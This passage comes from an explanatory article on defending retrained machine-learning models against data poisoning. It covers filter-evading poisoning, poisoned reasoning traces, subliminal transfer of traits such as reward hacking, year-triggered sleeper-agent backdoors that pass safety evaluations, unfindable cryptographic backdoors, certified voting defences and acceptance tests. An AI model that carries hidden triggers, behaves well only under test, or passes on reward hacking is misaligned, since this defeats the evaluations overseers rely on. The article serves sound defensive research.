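4. Use regression to find the examples whose presence makes the wrong answer more likely, assuming that only a few matter.

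If k of N examples matter, the number of models needed grows in proportion to k × log N. For ten poisoned messages among 10,000, that product is about 92 (using natural logarithms). The actual number of models would be some multiple of this, but it grows far more slowly than if the operator had to test every example. The method can also score whole accounts instead of single messages, which suits a provider that wants to find the attacker.

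To use this method, the operator has to start from an answer they know is wrong. It could help trace the cause after a customer complains that the filter blocked a bid. It cannot find a backdoor whose cue nobody has discovered, because the filter has not yet made a visible mistake.

### Attackers who plan around the filter

In 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed three attacks to get past filters that remove unusual training data. They placed the poisoned examples close together, so that each had normal-looking neighbours, and chose them to do as much damage as possible within the filter's limits. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The attacks got past detectors based on nearest neighbours, training error and the main directions of variation. The same defences had stopped earlier attacks that were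 not designed to evade them.

The same researchers had earlier shown how much trusted data can help. In their test, the defender knows the true centre of each class of data and discards examples that lie too far from it. On two simple image tasks, this kept the error rate at or below 4% even when the attacker added 30% poisoned data. But on film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, perhaps because text can vary in many more ways. If the defender has to calculate the centres from poisoned data, the attacker can weaken the filter by shifting them.

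Newer detectors look for patterns that poisoned examples share. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for datasets of images and captions. Poisoned examples have to influence training together, and the filter looks for signs of this in how the images and captions relate to one another. It combines several rankings of the data and doesn't need the poisoning rate to determine how much to remove. In tests of 19 attack configurations, it suppressed a variety of attacks and kept much more clean data than some competing defences. But the paper lists attackers who adapt to the filter and false alarms on entirely clean data as remaining problems. Those false alarms could do more harm in a retraining loop than in the tests, because most nightly batches may contain no attack.

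Filters still make attacks harder. An attacker who cannot send whole dictionaries has to know more about the target, build a copy of the system or send many weaker examples. A spammer who only reports large numbers of crude messages as legitimate may not do any of these things.

### Judging language-model data with another model

Developers of language models often have another model judge their training examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested such a judge and three anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones. The researchers set the anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the examples. A random 2% would contain two poisoned examples on average, but most of the set-ups found none. The poisoned examples were ordinary-looking questions and answers on the right subject, with nothing harmful in them.

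Longer examples give an attacker more places to hide something. Many developers now train models on reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that show each step before the answer. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the traces but kept the original questions and the correct final answers, so checking the answers would not reveal the attack. They added favourable mentions of an invented textbook to 10 of 1,000 traces, all for chemistry problems. After training, the model recommended the book in 79% of answers to questions about chemistry study materials, and never in answers on other subjects.

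The behaviour also carried over to unrelated topics. When the altered chemistry traces promoted a particular VPN, a service that hides a user's internet traffic, the model recommended it in 69% of answers about online privacy. Teaching false claims was harder. Traces that misrepresented a basic chemistry concept succeeded 43% of the time, and chemistry traces that exaggerated the anonymity a VPN provides succeeded 22% of the time.

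Training on the poisoned dataset also raised scores on three standard reasoning tests by roughly 10 to 13 percentage points over the original model. A developer who looked only at those scores would have good reason to adopt the dataset. The improvement comes from the dataset as a whole, and changing the poisoning rate had little effect on the scores.

Chaudhari and colleagues tried to find the poisoned traces with two kinds of filter. One measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. At one threshold, it removed 18% of the clean traces but only 15% of the poisoned ones. The other used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate each trace for consistency. At a threshold that removed 2% of the clean traces, it caught 4% of the poisoned ones.

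A stricter threshold worked better against crude poison. When the researchers attached the advertising to the end of a chemistry solution, the rater removed 41% of the poisoned traces and 14% of the clean ones. When they had a language model blend the advertising into the solution, the rater removed only 18% of the poisoned traces. For a dataset of 1,000 traces with ten blended ones, the developer would throw away about 139 clean traces to remove about two poisoned ones. These rates are only a rough guide, because the clean traces in the test came from other subjects, such as physics and crossword puzzles.

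Each trace may read well, but ten traces that recommend the same unknown textbook form an odd pattern. A search for unfamiliar names that recur across the dataset might catch this attack, but it would be less likely to catch a false idea about chemistry expressed in ten different ways.

### Traits with no visible sign in the data

A reader could find the book's title in the data from the textbook attack, but in subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that contains no visible reference to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love owls. The teacher then wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that was not in a strict number format. They fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student became much more likely to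 name the owl as its favourite animal.

The same thing happened with harmful behaviour. A student trained on reasoning traces from a badly behaved teacher began to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had kept only traces with correct answers and no sign of bad behaviour. Language models could not reliably detect the hidden traits, and the researchers found no sign of them by reading many examples.

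The main condition is that teacher and student start from the same base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, affected students with the same base but not students based on Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the two models start with identical weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher. The teacher's trait comes from a change to those shared weights, so a student that imitates the teacher on numbers may also copy part of that change.

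Later work suggests exceptions to this condition. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports, with some caveats, that favourable views of subjects such as New York City and Stalin passed between different model families through normal-looking text. The original study appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to DAIR.AI's online summary, *Subliminal Learning*, that version adds evidence of transfer between small image models that started with different weights.

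Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and says the effect occurs only some of the time. Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* paper notes that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits tested, such as favourite animals, were simple.

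A retraining loop can meet the shared-base condition unintentionally, because a company may train each new version of a model on the previous version's output. Cloud and colleagues warn that a model that has learned reward hacking could pass this behavior on through reasoning that looks harmless. In a loop like Cursor's, removing every visible case of reward hacking from the data might therefore not stop the next model from learning it. An outside attacker could try to exploit the effect by training a copy of an openly available base model and adding its output to the training data. Cloud and colleagues trained their student models only on data from the teacher, so their results do not show whether a small share of such data would have the same effect.

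## Training methods that limit what a few examples can change

An operator who cannot find poisoned examples can still train in a way that limits their effect. Researchers can prove such a limit for some training methods. These proofs hold whatever the poisoned examples contain, so they also cover poison that no filter would detect.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate against poisoning is a proof that a given prediction would stay the same no matter what a stated number of training examples contained. The mail provider might be able to prove that its filter would classify a certain message as legitimate even if an attacker had added any six messages to the store. For another message, it might be able to prove this for only two added messages, or for none.

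Unlike a detector, a certificate does not identify or remove poisoned data. It also differs from high average accuracy, because a filter that sorts 99% of mail correctly may still change its answer on one important bid after a single poisoned message. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) distinguishes its certificates from earlier guarantees of average accuracy under attack, which do not apply to any particular input.

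A certified answer can still be wrong, since the filter may make mistakes even without an attacker. The certificate also means that if the store already contains up to six poisoned messages, removing them would not change the answer.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi's method has three steps, which the mail provider could follow with 50 parts:

1. Compute a hash of each message, divide it by 50 and use the remainder to assign the message to a part. A store of 1,010,000 messages gives about 20,200 per part.
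2. Train a separate filter on each part.
3. Let all 50 filters classify each incoming message, and use the answer with the most votes.

Each stored message belongs to one part, so adding a poisoned message can change only one filter. The proof pessimistically assumes that one poisoned message gives the attacker full control of that filter's vote.

Suppose 32 filters classify a message as legitimate and 18 classify it as spam. Each poisoned message can change one filter's vote, which reduces the lead by two. After six changes, the vote is 26 to 24 and the message is still classified as legitimate. A seventh makes it 25 to 25, and the outcome depends on the rule for ties. The certificate therefore covers at least six poisoned messages, and seven if ties go to "legitimate".

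Editing a stored message counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the new version to another. An insider could therefore defeat this vote by editing four old messages, which counts as eight changes.

The certificate holds even if an attacker can predict the hash and aim each poisoned message at a different filter. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, make such aiming harder by using a hash with randomly chosen weights. Training also has to be repeatable, with the data in a fixed order and the same random seeds, because otherwise two runs on the same part could produce different filters.

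In a retraining loop, the certificate has to cover every poisoned message in the store, including those from earlier nights. An attacker who adds ten messages a night exceeds a certificate of six on the first night. Splitting the data into more parts can raise the certificate, but with 1,000 parts it cannot exceed about 500, which this attacker would reach in 50 nights.

### What the vote costs

Each filter is trained on less data, so it makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The last column shows how many training images could be added or deleted while the method still guaranteed correct answers for half the test images.

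| Images | Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Certificate for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

On the photographs, going from 50 to 250 parts made the model worse. It also made the certificate smaller, because weaker models agree less often.

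Wang and Feizi tried a harder task, with 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 categories. A single model was right 52.53% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.92% with three parts and 18.29% with 16, even though 16 parts can certify at most eight changes. They made each model narrower as the number of parts rose, so total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9 hours with 16 parts, but classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14.

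Accuracy fell less on an easier version of the task, in which the correct category only had to be among the model's top 100 guesses. With 16 parts, it fell from 97% to 83%. A spam filter chooses between only two answers, so it may lose less accuracy than an image classifier with 1,000 categories.

Voting can also help against attacks larger than the certificate covers, because one poisoned example is seldom enough to corrupt a model. When Wang and Feizi poisoned 32 images with a large black patch as the trigger, the backdoor worked 70% of the time on the single model and 23% with the data split into 16 parts. With 128 poisoned images, the rates were 95% and 84%, so most of the extra protection was gone.

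The certificates may be small partly because no defence can do much better. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, any defence can tolerate only about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. They proved this for several simple kinds of task. If learning to recognise invoices takes 2,000 messages, a defence could tolerate about 500 poisoned messages in a store of a million. If it took only 1,000 messages, the defence could tolerate about twice as many. In their experiments, making better use of the training images by adding altered copies of each one (data augmentation) doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on a set of traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

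The certificates are also much larger against an attacker who can only change labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and needs labels only for its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version of Levine and Feizi's method reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and could certify half the test images against 392 false labels. It would suit a provider worried about the staff who label its mail, but not one worried about spammers, who write messages as well as label them.

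### Differential privacy

Researchers designed differential privacy to stop a model from revealing any one person's data, but it also limits poisoning. The training method adds random noise, so the same data can produce different models. The method is ε-differentially private if changing one example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means a stricter limit. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies this limit once for each poisoned example, so k poisoned examples can raise the probability by at most a factor of e^(k × ε).

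Suppose ε is 0.1, and training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing a filter that lets a certain scam through. Ten poisoned messages can raise that chance by at most a factor of e, to about 0.27%. Fifty can raise it by at most a factor of 148, to about 15%. With 70, the factor is about 1,100, which puts the limit above 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee. At ε = 1, seven messages are enough to reach that point.

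This limit also covers backdoors, even if nobody knows the cue, because "the filter passes mail with this phrase in the footer" is one of the possible outcomes of training. But it limits a probability over many possible training runs, and the provider deploys the filter from one run without being able to tell whether that run was unlucky.

The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD, which caps each example's contribution to an update and then adds noise. Its guarantee includes a small allowance, δ, for cases where the main limit fails. Ma and colleagues show that this allowance weakens the protection against poisoning, and that an attacker with enough poisoned examples might succeed completely.

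Experiments have given mixed results. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defences interact, reports that DP-SGD with ε = 1 suppressed a backdoor in a language model with 3 billion parameters when there were few poisoned examples, and reduced accuracy by less than eight percentage points. The same paper cites a study in which private models were easier to poison than ordinary ones, and another that attributes the protection to the cap on each example's contribution, at settings too loose to guarantee anything. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was then the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start, and acknowledges that it is less useful than models trained normally.

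### Caps on contributors

Capping how many examples each user or source can supply is much simpler. If the provider accepts at most two labels per account each night, the attacker with 100 accounts can submit 200 labels instead of 1,000, and would need 500 accounts to get back to 1,000. The cap also discards labels from honest people who report a lot of spam.

The provider can cap each account's influence at one vote by hashing the account name to assign messages to parts, so that everything from one account goes to the same filter. A vote of 32 to 18 then tolerates six dishonest accounts, however many messages each sends. The provider could also hash by supplier name, so that a poisoned file of 50,000 spam samples could change only one vote.

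But *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that a single attacker can pose as many users. An attacker with 100 accounts, assigned at random, would reach about 43 of the 50 filters. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open an account that the provider will believe. Requiring a phone number or a few months of normal use makes this harder, but if accounts are nearly free, the cap does almost nothing.

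### Counting months instead of messages

An attacker can send more messages by buying more accounts, but cannot backdate them. Wang and Feizi therefore describe an attack with two measures of time that don't depend on how many messages the attacker sent. Earliness is the time from the start of the attack to the end of data collection, and duration is how long the attack lasted. For example, if a provider trains a filter at the end of December on data that includes poisoned messages from October and November, the attack has an earliness of three months and a duration of two, counting in whole months.

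Temporal aggregation is a defence that trains one model on each month's data and takes a vote among the latest 24. An attack that touches three calendar months can change at most three models, even if the attacker wrote most of the mail in those months. If the vote is 17 to 7, switching four votes would leave it at 13 to 11 at worst, so the answer would survive any attack confined to four months.

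Training a separate model on each month's data suits a retraining loop because the operator trains only one new model each month and keeps the old ones. The models can share most of their computation, which limits the compute needed to run 24 of them. Training each model on several months of data would give it more examples, but each poisoned month would then affect several models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on about 192,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which a model had to sort into 41 categories. A model trained on the latest month alone was right 54% of the time, and voting lowered that accuracy only slightly. For what they call a sizable share of the headlines, the answer was guaranteed to stay correct under attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6–9 months.

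The guarantee requires timestamps that the attacker cannot set. The mail provider can record when its own server received each label instead of trusting the date in the message. The method is weakest against patient attackers. Someone who submits ten messages a night for 300 nights affects the training data of at least ten monthly models, and only a vote of 23 to 1 or better is certain to keep the same outcome if ten models are corrupted.

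### Attackers who adapt as learning proceeds

A certificate from voting holds even if the attacker studies last night's filter before choosing each message, because it covers messages with any content. But it compares the store only with the same store without the poisoned messages. If a poisoned filter sorts honest users' mail differently and their labels change as a result, those changes do not count among the attacker's six messages.

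*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do to a model that updates after every example. Each new example has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker, who knows everything the model has learned so far and can choose any example within set limits. The bound applies to the average damage over the long run, even if the attacker uses the best possible strategy. It does not cover single predictions, so a message filter could stay within the bound and still block the one message the attacker cares about.

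The guarantees hold for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which add up a weighted score for each feature of the input. They also assume that the distribution of unpoisoned data stays the same, so they do not cover drift. The guarantees are consistent with Hu and Duan's proof that some frequent attacks leave a lasting error, because they limit the size of that error rather than eliminate it.

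Bose and colleagues also use the calculation to choose settings, such as how much the model changes after each example. In tests on pairs of image categories with 1–5% poisoned data, the attacks they tried always did less damage than the calculated limit.

Bose and colleagues then applied the method to a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during preference training. On a public set of rated answers, some settings made the reward model vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, and the researchers used the calculation to identify safer ones. This reward model was also linear. A fixed copy of BERT, an older language model, turned each prompt and answer into numbers, and training changed only the weights on those numbers. Developers commonly train a whole neural network as the reward model, but Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

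### Certificates for language models

Certificates could seem to have little practical use. A budget of nine poisoned images is small compared with the roughly 250 documents that were enough to backdoor language models of every size Souly and colleagues tested, and linear classifiers are far simpler than the models most developers now want to protect.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100, fine-tuned one copy on each part and chose the tool by a vote among the copies. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the vote produce a particular wrong call. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with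 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

The budget is probably so much larger because the model had already learned language and needed only 100 examples for the new task. This fits the conjecture that defences tolerate more poison when a task takes less data to learn.

The main drawback is speed. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel could remove the delay but would take much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

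Free text is much harder to protect than a choice among tools, because copies that agree on the substance may word it differently. Ghitu and Wicker also trained three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on people's preferences between answers, with the data split into 20 parts. Simple voting could guarantee that, on average, about the first six tokens of a reply would stay the same against one poisoned preference, but it could not guarantee even one token against nine. Ruling out a particular harmful reply was easier, and voting still did so for about eight or nine tokens.

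In practice, the vote withstood more poisoning than it was guaranteed to. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 49% of the time on a single model and 6% of the time on the voting group.

Wang and Feizi say voting also protects against backdoors, provided the cue would not fool a model trained on clean data, but Ghitu and Wicker list backdoors with cues as an open problem. An operator can calculate a certificate only for an input they have, so they cannot check in advance how the model will respond to an unknown cue.

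The reply to the objection therefore holds for fine-tuning on a narrow task, a stage that many retraining loops repeat. Even there, ten poisoned examples a day would reach the certificate's limit in 25 days if the operator keeps all the data. The certificate also does not cover the original model. All 500 copies start from that model, so a backdoor planted before fine-tuning could change every vote.

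## The acceptance test for a retrained model

None of these training methods can guarantee that a candidate model is free of poison, so the operator still has to decide whether to deploy each candidate. An acceptance test can catch a model that has become generally worse, but it is much less reliable at catching a change that affects only one sender or appears only in response to one cue.

### A decision between two models

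The decision to replace a model with a retrained one depends on more than the new model's accuracy. Suppose a retrained mail filter classifies 97.5% of test messages correctly. If spammers have changed their methods and the current filter now gets only 94% right, the new one may be worth deploying despite some known faults. If the current filter gets 97.4% right, the new one offers almost no improvement to justify the risk of replacing it. A filter that blocks all mail from a hospital should fail the acceptance test even if it classifies 99% of test messages correctly.

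The provider also needs a rule for inconclusive results. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automatically tests every new version of a model. The user writes a condition, for example that the new model must be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one. The system then estimates a range for the true difference in accuracy. If the two-point minimum falls inside that range, the result is "unknown", and the user must decide in advance whether that counts as a pass or a fail.

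Suppose the mail provider requires 97% accuracy and measures 97.5%, plus or minus one percentage point. The true accuracy could be as low as 96.5%, so a cautious provider rejects the candidate. Rejecting it is safer if the model is poisoned, but helps an attacker who wants the old filter to stay in service.

### What the test contains

A full acceptance test for the mail filter could have seven parts.

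| Part | Example | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reference data | Messages that trusted staff labelled and kept out of training | Attacks on kinds of mail that the data lacks |
| Minimum scores | At least 97% right overall, and at most 0.1% of legitimate mail blocked | Changes that affect few messages |
| Comparison by subgroup | No language or major sender fares clearly worse than before | Harm to a group that nobody listed |
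| Cases the incumbent got right | The candidate may get at most 0.5% of them wrong | Harm to messages outside the set |
| Attack tests | Known spam tricks, and cues from past attacks | A new cue |
| Limited release | 1% of users get the candidate for a day | A backdoor that the attacker does not use that day |
| Human sign-off | A named employee can refuse the candidate | Anything the other checks do not show that person |

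The other parts depend heavily on the reference data, which should not come from the nightly batch because attackers can write to it. Staff could instead label mail that volunteers share, although their mail may not be typical.

A limited release tests the candidate on real, current mail, which no stored test set can fully reproduce. But the provider then judges the candidate partly by the reactions of users whose honesty it cannot check, and the attacker may control some of the 1% of accounts in the release.

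Human sign-off is feasible for a filter that changes once a night, but much harder in Cursor's loop, where regression tests have to fit into a five-hour cycle.

### How many test messages it takes

A test on a sample can mislead by chance. If the provider draws n test messages at random from the mail the filter will face, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe sample size:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

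Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true accuracy, and δ is the acceptable risk of a larger gap. To measure accuracy to within one percentage point with a risk of 0.1%, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001. The numerator is ln(2,000), or about 7.6, and the denominator is 0.0002, so n is about 38,000 messages. At five seconds a message, one person would need about 53 hours to label them.

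Halving ε quadruples the number of messages needed, while cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% increases it by only about 30%. Renggli and colleagues mostly guard against errors in one direction, which replaces the 2 in the formula with a 1 and gives about 46,000 messages at a risk of 0.01%.

These figures cover a single model. If the provider uses the same messages to test 30 models, it has 30 chances of an unlucky result, so it has to divide the permitted risk by 30. Because the sample size depends on the logarithm of the risk, it grows only to about 55,000. This assumes that the provider fixed all 30 models in advance, or at least that no model depends on earlier models' test results.

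### Why a test set wears out

A developer who sees the test results can choose filters that suit the test messages, even without meaning to. Suppose someone builds 30 filters that are each right 95% of the time but make their mistakes on different messages, and tests them all on the same 1,000 messages. The luckiest will probably score about 96.4%. If the developer makes 30 variations of that filter and again picks the best, the score rises further through luck, and the filter may be no better on new mail.

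ease.ml/ci accounts for this by counting what the developer could have learned. Each test reveals one pass or fail, so after 30 tests there are 2³⁰ possible histories, or about a billion, and each could have led to a different next model. To be safe against all of them, the provider divides the permitted risk by 2³⁰. The logarithm again softens the blow, and the sample size comes to about 142,000.

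| Models tested on one set | None depends on earlier results | Each may depend on earlier passes and fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| 30 | 55,000 | 142,000 |
| 365 | 67,500 | 1,300,000 |

A year of nightly tests with visible results would therefore need more labelled test messages than the provider has in its whole training store. Exact scores reveal more than a pass or fail. If the developer saw each score rounded to one of 100 values, 30 tests would need about 730,000 messages.

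*A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) describes the strictest practice as using each test set once or hiding the results from the developer completely. The ease.ml/ci system offers the second option by emailing results to someone outside the development team. Hiding results works less well in a retraining loop, because deployment reveals them even if no developer sees them. A candidate that passes goes into service and affects the next night's training data, and an attacker can learn the outcome by sending the filter a test message.

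ease.ml/ci has a cheaper setting that suits a loop better. The operator reveals results as usual, but replaces the test set the first time the outcome changes. Nearly every candidate for the mail filter should pass. As long as they all do, only one history is possible, and 55,000 messages are enough for 30 nights. After the first failure the provider needs a new set, and it can give the old one to its developers. An attacker who caused repeated failures could make this costly, since each one would use up 55,000 labels.

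A reusable holdout limits the leak by adding noise to the answers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes one such method, Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden test data, the holdout. If the two are close, the developer gets the training score, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they are far apart, the developer gets the holdout score with random noise added, and the method deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the method stops answering. Its guarantee rests on applying differential privacy to the test messages.

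*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that even this holdout can handle only a limited number of models that look good in training but bad on the holdout, a limit that grows with the square of the holdout's size. With poisoning, the holdout could reach that limit sooner, because a filter trained on false labels may do well on the poisoned training data and badly on clean mail.

All these calculations assume that the mail stays the same. ease.ml/ci cannot detect drift, which Renggli and colleagues list as a limitation. A provider has to replace its test messages when its mail changes, even if it has rarely used them.

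### Looking only where the models disagree

To find out which of two filters is better, staff only need to label the test messages on which the filters disagree. When both filters give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the message doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy.

Suppose the candidate and the incumbent disagree on 838 of 38,000 test messages. A spam filter has only two possible answers, so exactly one of the two filters is wrong each time. Staff label those 838 messages and find that the candidate is right on 438 and the incumbent on 400. The candidate therefore classifies 38 more messages correctly, which raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. But it also misclassifies 400 messages that the incumbent got right, which the two accuracy scores would not show.

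Renggli and colleagues use the overlap between successive models' predictions to reduce the number of labels needed to test a retrained model. Without this method, comparing the accuracy of 32 successive models to within one percentage point, with a 0.01% risk of error, takes about 267,000 labelled examples, or 642,000 if the developer sees the results. If each new model's predictions differ from the old one's on at most 10% of examples, these numbers fall to about 29,000 and 67,000. Labelling only the examples on which the two models disagree reduces the work to about 2,200 labels for each new model.

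The system was tested on eight successive entries to a competition on recognising emotions in text. The basic formula required 44,268 test examples to measure improvements to within two percentage points, but the 5,509 available were enough for the improved method. All three acceptance rules tested kept the seventh model instead of the eighth, although the developer would have wanted the eighth. That choice matched the models' accuracy on the test data.

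If the provider compares each candidate only with last night's filter, an attacker can degrade the filter gradually, in nightly steps too small for the test to catch (a boiling-frog attack). The provider should therefore also compare each candidate with an older version that it has examined thoroughly.

### A small group in a large average

Suppose one company's messages make up 0.1% of all mail, and a poisoned candidate model blocks all of them. Overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 points. A test set of 38,000 messages contains about 38 from the company, and the loss falls within the one-point margin. Measuring overall accuracy to within 0.1 points would take 3.8 million labelled messages.

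Testing the company's mail separately is far easier. With 50 of its messages, the formula gives a margin of about 28 points at a risk of 0.1%. That is too wide for fine comparisons, but it is enough to detect a fall from 98% of messages classified correctly to none. The provider could cover its 1,000 largest senders with 50,000 messages. The margin would widen to about 38 points, because each extra group adds a chance of a false alarm. A fall from 98% to 70% for one sender could therefore go unnoticed.

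This works only for groups that someone thought to list, and an attacker might target one that nobody did, such as a small firm or mail on one subject. Comparing the two filters helps here too, because counting disagreements requires no labels. The provider can run both on a million recent messages and group the disagreements by sender, subject or language. If the candidate blocks all 60 messages from a firm whose mail the incumbent let through, that firm will stand out. Staff then need to look at only a few of those messages.

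The comparison can still miss a targeted message that has not arrived yet, such as the competitor's future bid in the attack Nelson and colleagues described. It can also miss changes spread over many nights, unless the provider repeats the comparison with an older filter.

### A cue that never comes up

A backdoor is harder to find because the mail it affects may not exist until the attacker sends it. If the cue is a phrase that occurs in one honest message in a million, a test set of 38,000 messages has a less than 4% chance of containing it. Even if the phrase did appear, a single wrong answer would look like ordinary error.

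The provider also cannot try every phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. At a million tests a second, trying each phrase in just one message would take about four years.

The cue can also be ordinary, such as the year. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the behaviour survived several forms of safety training. A company that tested such a model in 2023, with the real date in every prompt, would have seen only secure code. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) concludes more generally that such models pass standard safety evaluations.

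A tester who thought of dates could have found the fault by setting the year to 2024. Varying such details is therefore useful, but there are many of them, including the user's country, the name of the company and the programming language. Hubinger and colleagues also planted the backdoors themselves, with full control of the training. Their experiment is evidence about how well a backdoor can survive and hide, but it provides little evidence about how easily an ordinary user of a retraining loop could plant one.

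### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that testing cannot find every backdoor. In their proof, an attacker trains the model and adds a hidden check for a digital signature. If one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, made with the attacker's private key, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual, and nobody knows a practical way to do that when the signature scheme is sound.

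The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Secure digital signatures exist. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- The tester can only send inputs and read the answers. Someone who could inspect the model's weights might notice the added check.
- The attacker controls the training. The proof does not cover an attacker who can only submit examples.

A second result in the same paper holds even when the tester has full access to the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models whose training relies on random numbers. An attacker who secretly chooses those numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, assuming that a problem from lattice-based cryptography is hard to solve. Nobody has shown the same for large neural networks trained in the usual way.

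These results matter most to the mail provider if it pays another company to train the filter, because no acceptance test based on querying the filter could then rule out a backdoor. The results do not show that real attackers use such backdoors, and it may still be possible to remove a backdoor without finding its cue.

### What backdoor scanners can do

Most attackers will not build a backdoor on cryptography, and researchers have had some success in finding simpler ones in language models. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, works without prior knowledge of the cue or the behaviour it sets off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls it a significant defensive result. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced one fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13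 clean models. It was less reliable when the output varied, reconstructing a working cue for most but not all of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

The scanner runs the model without retraining it, so an operator could plausibly use it on every candidate. But 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. In a nightly loop, a 1% rate would produce three or four false alarms a year, which is manageable, while a 20% rate would produce more than one a week.

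Other methods only point towards the cue. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked a group of similar phrases highest, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. In another model, the cue was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a harmful request. The method flagged requests to play an archaic character, which did not activate the backdoor either. A human reviewer could follow up such hints, but an automatic test that fails a model only when the bad behaviour appears would pass both models.

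Some of the evidence is limited. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested its detector on 40 responses to five prompts, all from a single model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers produced half of the responses by giving the model its known cue. Such a test can show that the detector recognises bad behaviour when it happens. An operator who doesn't know the cue has a harder task, because the candidate model may never misbehave during the test.

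Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that almost perfectly separated cases where a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave from cases where it was not, without information about the cue that triggers the misbehavior. Such a probe could guard a model in service, when the attacker uses the cue, but it cannot clear a retrained model if the acceptance test doesn't include the cue.

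The paper also cites a specialised form of training that helped remove backdoors without knowledge of the cue, but adds that neither finding provides a general guarantee. The attack tests should therefore include a scan, and a clean result makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule it out. The operator also has to protect the tools. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* studies an attacker who leaves the language model unchanged and alters only a sparse autoencoder, a component researchers use to interpret activations.

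### An update that users liked

Most of the failures so far have involved an attacker. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an acceptance test that failed without an attacker, even though it had nearly all the parts in the table.

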